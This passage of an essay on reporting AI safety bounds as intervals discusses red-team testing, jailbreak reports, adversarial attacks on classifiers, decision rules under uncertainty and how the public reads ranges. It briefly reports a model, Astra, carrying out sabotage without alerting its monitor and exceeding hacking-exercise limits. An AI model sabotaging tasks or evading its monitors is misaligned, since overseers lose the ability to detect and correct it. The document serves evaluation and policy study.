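Publishing failures could help attackers, but most of the fields carry little risk, since a success rate and a date don't reveal how an attack works. OpenAI already publishes an example, with details removed, in which Astra carried out sabotage without alerting its monitor. The effort field is more sensitive, because learning that a tester needed only three hours may persuade someone to try. A developer could wait to publish until it has fixed the flaw, as SecureBio in effect did by publishing its findings a month after reporting them to OpenAI. The time limit that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreak reports would stop a developer from waiting indefinitely.

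Developers could also choose properties that make their models look good. For example, two entries for Astra could both cover staying within the limits of a hacking exercise, but the one based on the planted service would have a demonstrated bound of 0%, while the one based on the institute's exercises would start at 12%. A common list of properties and threat models, drawn up by people outside the companies, would make such selection harder, but developers would then have a reason to train their models for whatever is on the list. Keeping the attacks secret would reduce that problem. OpenAI does something similar in its fixed set of jailbreaks, where half of the prompts come from an attacking model that it didn't use to generate training data.

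A common list would also need a rule for retiring tests. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. That is reasonable, but readers can no longer use those tests to compare new models with earlier ones. OpenAI is also replacing two biology tests, but it printed their results one last time alongside those of the new tests, so readers can relate the old scores to the new ones.

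Keeping entries up to date would take work, though developers already revise their cards often. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores affected by a misconfigured test. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists eight cards in the Gemini family dated between 13 August and 5 November 2026. Editing the text takes little work compared with repeating the search for failures, and models change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared 11 weeks after the Astra card. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones and adjusted when the new models refuse high-risk requests.

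Rerunning known attacks on each new version takes much less work than a fresh search, but if the attacks fail, the rerun doesn't establish a demonstrated bound. The entry should therefore list the dates of the last full search and the last rerun separately, so that readers don't mistake a rerun for a full search.

Someone other than the developer also needs to check the entry. An outside tester can confirm a demonstrated bound by repeating the attack on the named version, if the developer keeps that version available. Checking that nobody knows of a worse failure is much harder, because non-disclosure agreements can hide one. A regulator could require the developer to state that it has disclosed the worst result it knows of, and penalise a false statement.

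Access limits what outside testers can add. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of some long runs. An entry could list the checker, the length of access and the materials provided. If a proof is ever entered in the empty guarantee field, a computer could check its steps, but the checker would still have to confirm that the proof describes the model and settings people use.

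## How to read and act on a wide interval

The draft entry for GPT-6 Astra runs from 8.5% to 100%, so it rules out only values below 8.5%. Other intervals range in width from less than a percentage point to the whole scale. The table omits safety cases and system cards because their bounds come from tests and proofs like those listed.

| Quantity | Basis of the demonstrated bound | What the proved bound assumes | Typical width | Latest move |
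|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of image classifiers | Attacks on each test image | Pixel changes within a set limit | 0.4 to 3 points after training for verification; usually 40 or more otherwise | Demonstrated: an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered 75.28% to 73.10% |
| Privacy loss (ε) of DP-SGD, with a proved limit of 8 | Planted canaries, often with a model of the noise | Code that matches the algorithm | About 1 if the auditor sees every step; about 6 if not | Demonstrated: better statistics raised one-run audits from 4.7 to about 6.7 |
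| Security level of ciphers and signatures | Calculated cost of the best known attack | Unproved hardness of a mathematical problem | Everything below the best attack | Demonstrated: a hidden symmetry lowered HAWK-512 from 150 bits to 108 |
| Failure rate of critical software | Failures in tests, often none | No proof; a confidence limit assumes that tests match use | Nearly the whole scale | Neither: at Sizewell B, regulators relaxed the requirement |
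| Longest running time of a control program | Longest measured run | A correct model of the processor | Tens of percent | Proved: in the worked example, a fact about a backup device lowers it from 440 to 320 microseconds |
| Probability of a harmful answer to one prompt | Harmful branches found | Fixed settings and very short answers | 0.4 to 29 points | Both: extra model runs resolve more branches |
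| Robust accuracy of small text classifiers | Synonym swaps that change the label | Listed synonyms only | About 50 points; under 12 after training for verification | Proved: 72.2% for a network trained for verification, against 0 for ordinary ones |
| Cost of defeating a chatbot's safeguards | Cheapest known jailbreak | No proof | Everything below the cheapest jailbreak | Demonstrated: OpenAI blocked the reported attacks on GPT-5.6, so the old bound no longer applies |

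The intervals are narrow where someone chose a system or question that made the proof easier, such as a network trained for verification, a predictable processor or a very short answer. Large chatbots have none of these advantages.

### Where the width comes from

A weak attack leaves the demonstrated bound too favourable. Testers can recognise a weak attack when a different one does much more damage. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one kind of CIFAR-10 network was 51.31% accurate under a 50-step version of PGD and 42.43% accurate under AutoAttack. A tester who stopped at PGD would publish an interval about nine points too wide. Testers can narrow such an interval by trying more kinds of attack, including one designed for the system being tested.

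A loose proof leaves the proved bound too low. If a slower verifier raises the bound for the same network, the original proof was loose. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) trained a network with a published recipe called SABR and certified 46.29% of images at 2/255 with a quick verifier. The network still classified 64.06% correctly under attack, so the interval was almost 18 points wide. SABR's developers had reported certifying 62.84% for their own network with a slower verifier. The two networks aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that most of the 18 points came from the quick verifier. More computing time or a tighter verification method would narrow the interval. Retraining the network for verification would too, but it would produce a different system.

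An interval can also be wider because its two bounds use different threat models, which readers can spot by comparing the attacker's access under each bound. For DP-SGD, the audited privacy loss of 1.6 applies to an attacker who sees only the final model, while the proved limit of 8 applies to one who sees every training step. Narrowing this interval would take a better attack on the final model or a proof that accounts for the attacker's limited access.

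Sampling error is the easiest source to recognise because it shrinks predictably as the sample grows. Four times as many trials roughly halves the margin around a measured rate. Sampling error can also matter when an interval looks narrow. The student network's interval of 35.84% to 36.69% is exact for the 10,000 test images, but for new photographs of the same kind, each end is uncertain by about 0.94 percentage points, more than the width of the interval.

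A larger sample does not address the other three sources. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) makes the same distinction for social research, separating statistical imprecision from "identification" problems that would remain even with unlimited data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) uses the term "decisions under uncertainty" when the problem is imprecision and "decisions under ambiguity" when it is identification.

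### Midpoints and narrow intervals

The student's teacher, a network trained on attacked images, has an interval of 0 to 41.99%. The midpoint is 21%, but there is no evidence that the true value is near it. If a better verifier certified 30% of the images, the midpoint would rise to 36% without any change to the network.

The true value can lie close to the demonstrated bound or far from it, depending on the quality of the attack. An exact solver later showed that PGD had overstated the robust accuracy of one MNIST classifier by only 0.27 points. The published robust accuracy for k-Winners-Take-All was at least 45 points too high.

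A narrow interval shows that researchers know a system's robustness precisely, but the robustness itself may be poor. *CTBENCH* (2024) lists a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 35.28% and an accuracy under attack of 35.48%. The interval is 0.2 points wide, but the network misclassifies nearly two-thirds of the images under attack and more than half when not attacked.

### Three rules for choosing

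Suppose that an operator must choose between the teacher and the student and cares only about robust accuracy. Call the options A and B, with intervals from L_A to U_A and from L_B to U_B. The operator can use three rules that don't require probabilities:

- **Choose only if one interval lies wholly above the other.** A is certain to be better if L_A is greater than U_B.
- **Judge by the worst case.** This rule, called maximin, picks the option with the higher lower end.
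- **Minimise the maximum regret.** Regret is how far the chosen option falls short of the best available one. The regret of choosing A is at most U_B − L_A, and the regret of choosing B is at most U_A − L_B. The rule picks the option with the smaller maximum.

| | Interval | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | about 0 to 41.99% | about 0 | 36.69 − 0 = 36.69 points |
| Student | 35.84% to 36.69% | 35.84% | 41.99 − 35.84 = 6.15 points |

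The first rule gives no answer because the intervals overlap. The other two pick the student.

The first rule does settle the choice for the MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.3. Melis and colleagues certified that the student's robust accuracy is at least 93.98%, and attacks reduced the teacher's accuracy to 93.83%. The student is therefore more robust, because the teacher's robust accuracy can be no higher than 93.83%.

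It is sometimes possible to choose between two options even when their intervals overlap. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers between 4% and 100% of the time, and a second version adds a filter that can only block answers. Both versions might have almost the same interval, but the second can't be more harmful than the first. Manski's definition of dominance covers this case because it compares the options under each possible state of the world.

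The calculations also show which new results would change the decision. A stronger attack that reduced the teacher's accuracy below 35.84% would settle the choice in the student's favour. If a verifier certified more than 30.54% of images for the teacher, the teacher's maximum regret would fall below 6.15 points, making it the choice under the third rule.

With two options, minimising regret always favours the interval with the higher midpoint, because U_B − L_A < U_A − L_B rearranges to L_A + U_A > L_B + U_B. The midpoint isn't an estimate of the true value, and choosing by midpoint can fail with three or more options.

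The operator could also use both networks. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that dividing cases between two options lowers the maximum regret to the product of the options' separate maximum regrets divided by their sum. Here, sending a random 86% of images to the student and the rest to the teacher would lower the maximum regret from 6.15 to 5.27 points. The benefit would disappear if an attacker could resubmit an image until the weaker network received it.

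### How ordinary accuracy changes the choice

The teacher classifies 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, while the student classifies only 53.69% correctly. Most operators will receive a mixture of unaltered and attacked images, so they need the accuracy on that mixture.

| Share of images attacked | Teacher's overall accuracy | Student's overall accuracy | Better worst case | Smaller maximum regret |
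|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.2% to 70.4% | 51.9% to 52.0% | Teacher | Teacher |
| 50% | 36.8% to 57.8% | 44.8% to 45.2% | Student | Teacher |
| 100% | 0 to 42.0% | 35.8% to 36.7% | Student | Student |

If attackers alter less than 35% of the images, the teacher's interval lies entirely above the student's, so the operator can choose the teacher with confidence even though nobody has proved anything about its robustness. The worst-case rule switches to the student at about 36%, and minimax regret switches at about 57%. Between those shares the two rules disagree, and the operator has to decide which to follow.

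The table treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, a 10% share of attacked images has the same effect as a 53% share in the table, where the rules give different answers. The share may also rise after release if attackers learn that the system is easy to fool.

### Manski's case against incredible certitude

Manski argues that researchers should publish intervals even when they are uncomfortably wide. He uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, and he describes several practices that produce it. In "dueling certitudes", two sides make contradictory exact predictions from different assumptions. "Wishful extrapolation" is applying a result to a new setting without good reason. A developer would do this by treating a model's refusal rate on a benchmark as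 its refusal rate in deployment.

Manski argues that researchers adopt stronger assumptions than they can defend because scientists gain recognition for strong new findings and the public prefers simple analyses with clear recommendations. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility," a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger.

His alternative is to start with what the data show under the weakest assumptions, then add assumptions one at a time so that readers can see how much each one narrows the interval. Suppose 30% of the people surveyed don't reply. Without assumptions about them, the interval for the share of people who would answer "yes" is 30 points wide. Assuming they resemble the people who replied reduces the interval to a single number, but that assumption may be false. OpenAI used the same method when it scored biology tests twice, counting refusals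 first as wrong and then as right.

Several wide intervals can also combine into a narrow one. In Manski's example, three doctors' records give patients' chance of survival as 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie where all three intervals overlap, between 50% and 60%. The two widest intervals set both ends of that range, so a wide interval may still be worth publishing.

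A wide interval can still be useful. For the classifiers, an interval 42 points wide was enough to settle the choice when few images were attacked. The usual objection is that the intervals are too wide to help anyone. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful. The objection is much stronger when a bound is vacuous.

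*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) applies the argument to the American climate debate and concludes that admitting uncertainty should make discussion more productive, though it wouldn't end disagreements. As Manski acknowledges, the method assumes that the decision-maker can list every possible state of the world. It therefore can't account for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined.

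### Belief and plausibility

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are an extreme case of conflicting numbers. In one study, sceptics put the probability at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability describes such a risk poorly because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

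Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star?

| Measure | Meaning | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Evidence in favour | 1/6, the one known star |
| Plausibility | What the evidence against leaves open | 4/6, all sides except the two blanks |
| Probability | An estimate from the sides seen | 1/3 |

An expert can also express a view as three numbers that add up to 1, representing the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, the evidence that it won't, and ignorance. A probability of 25% could come from 0.25, 0.75 and 0 if the expert knows a great deal, or from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 if the expert knows almost nothing. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers ask not only how likely the catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and that it won't.

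These questions would be useful for risks that nobody can measure, such as large-scale misuse of biology. But the answers are still experts' judgements, and combining them is difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each expert is undecided about the rest, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If each instead assigns the rest to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, and another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation in results an important shortcoming. He also warns that belief and plausibility aren't always limits on a probability, so a report should label them separately from demonstrated and proved bounds.

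### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would object that rules without probabilities leave out useful evidence. The worst-case rule counts the teacher's robust accuracy as zero, but an operator may know that AutoAttack's estimate is usually close to the true robust accuracy for networks trained this way. That operator might expect the teacher's robust accuracy to be about 40%, and would then choose it over the student even if every image were attacked. An operator who thought all values from 0 to 41.99% equally likely would expect 21% and choose the student.

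On this view, any choice the operator makes implies an estimate of the teacher's accuracy. An operator who chooses the student for its robustness is acting as if the teacher's expected accuracy were below about 36%, and may as well state that estimate and defend it.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the operator then rejects can also change the choice between the others. Suppose network B has an interval of 40% to 50% and network C has an interval of 30% to 90%. The maximum regrets are 50 points for B and 20 for C, so the rule picks C. If an untested network with an interval of 0 to 100% is added, the maximum regrets become 60 for B, 70 for C and 90 for the untested network, so the rule switches to B. This is a serious problem in AI safety, where anyone can add an untested system with a vacuous interval.

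The weakness of the Bayesian approach is that someone has to choose the distribution. Lohn's estimate of 1/3 for the die assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. If each unseen side instead had an even chance of a star, the estimate would be 5/12. Both assumptions seem reasonable, and no evidence favours either. Assigning a probability to an attack that nobody has invented is even harder.

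Manski accepts the Bayesian rule for decision-makers who have a credible distribution and offers the other rules for those who don't. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) shows that the Bayesian, worst-case and regret rules generally give different answers when the evidence only bounds the truth. The Bayesian reply gives operators a good reason to add their own probabilities to a published interval, but it gives developers less reason to replace the interval with a single probability, because readers who disagree with the developer's assumptions couldn't recover the interval from that number. Conservative Bayesian inference, used by reliability engineers, is a useful compromise for someone who can defend one or two probabilities but not a whole distribution.

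### How people read ranges

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. Some participants read a single figure, such as one for unemployment, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the figure could be higher or lower.

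| | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 standard deviations | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range did little harm to trust, less than the vague sentence did. In a fifth experiment, on the live BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in the number or the statisticians.

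Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with a wider range. They told some of their 10,519 participants in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't change trust in the source. But they also cite a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists, and *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* notes that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

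Reporting both ends of an interval may earn more trust than reporting only the worse one. In research by Lauren Howe and colleagues on predictions of sea-level rise, Americans trusted scientists more when they read both the best and worst cases, but not when they read only the worst (Stanford News, 2019). The gain disappeared when the scientists added that nobody could quantify the full extent of the consequences. An honest interval claim may need a similar warning about attacks outside its threat model, so developers shouldn't count on gaining trust.

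These results are reassuring about trust but less so about understanding. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, it barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers might therefore react similarly to the student's 0.85-point interval and the teacher's 42-point interval.

Readers may also infer a likely value from the range. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, people who see only a range mostly think either that all values are equally likely or that the middle is likelier. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites studies in which people treated the upper limit of a risk as the most reliable estimate. A reader of the Astra entry might therefore conclude that attacks succeed about 54% of the time, or that they always succeed.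 The entry should explain in words that 8.5% is the worst result found and that 100% means nobody has proved a limit.

Most of these experiments used a best estimate with a fairly narrow range around it. None tested an interval like 8.5% to 100% with no best estimate, so its effect on trust is unknown.

### Training against a bound

Developers who publish a bound have a reason to improve it, and they can sometimes do so without making the system safer. For example, adversarial training can make the attack used in training fail while leaving the worst case as bad as before.

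*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* describes networks trained against a single-step attack, which takes little compute. With changes of up to 4/255, the networks were 61.58% accurate under AutoAttack. At 8/255, they classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to zero. A developer who tested only with the single-step attack could have missed this failure.

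The best protection is to test with attacks that the developer didn't use in training. Melis and colleagues did this only in part, because they trained the student against PGD and tested it with AutoAttack, which includes versions of PGD. Outside testers can go further by keeping their attacks secret and designing new ones for each system. A proved bound adds protection that doesn't depend on the choice of attack. When a filter lowered the audited privacy loss of DP-SGD almost to zero, the proved limit of 10 still applied to any record that the audits had missed.

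A proved bound is harder to game, because training against it lowers a limit that the worst loss can't exceed. However, the system may become worse in other ways. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Melis and colleagues compared a network trained only against the limit from interval bound propagation with one that also learned from attacked images:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
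|---|---|---|
| Proved limit only | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| Proved limit and attacked images | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Training mainly on the proved limit produced a network that did worse even on that limit, because interval propagation overestimates the harm an attack can do. When Melis and colleagues gave the limit less weight, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply when the weight became too small.

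Developers can improve a proved bound by choosing an easier property or a narrower threat model, so someone outside the company should set both before training begins. Testers can then attack the system just outside the threat model, for example by rotating images when the proof covers only changes to pixel values. The developer should publish the system's ordinary performance next to the interval.
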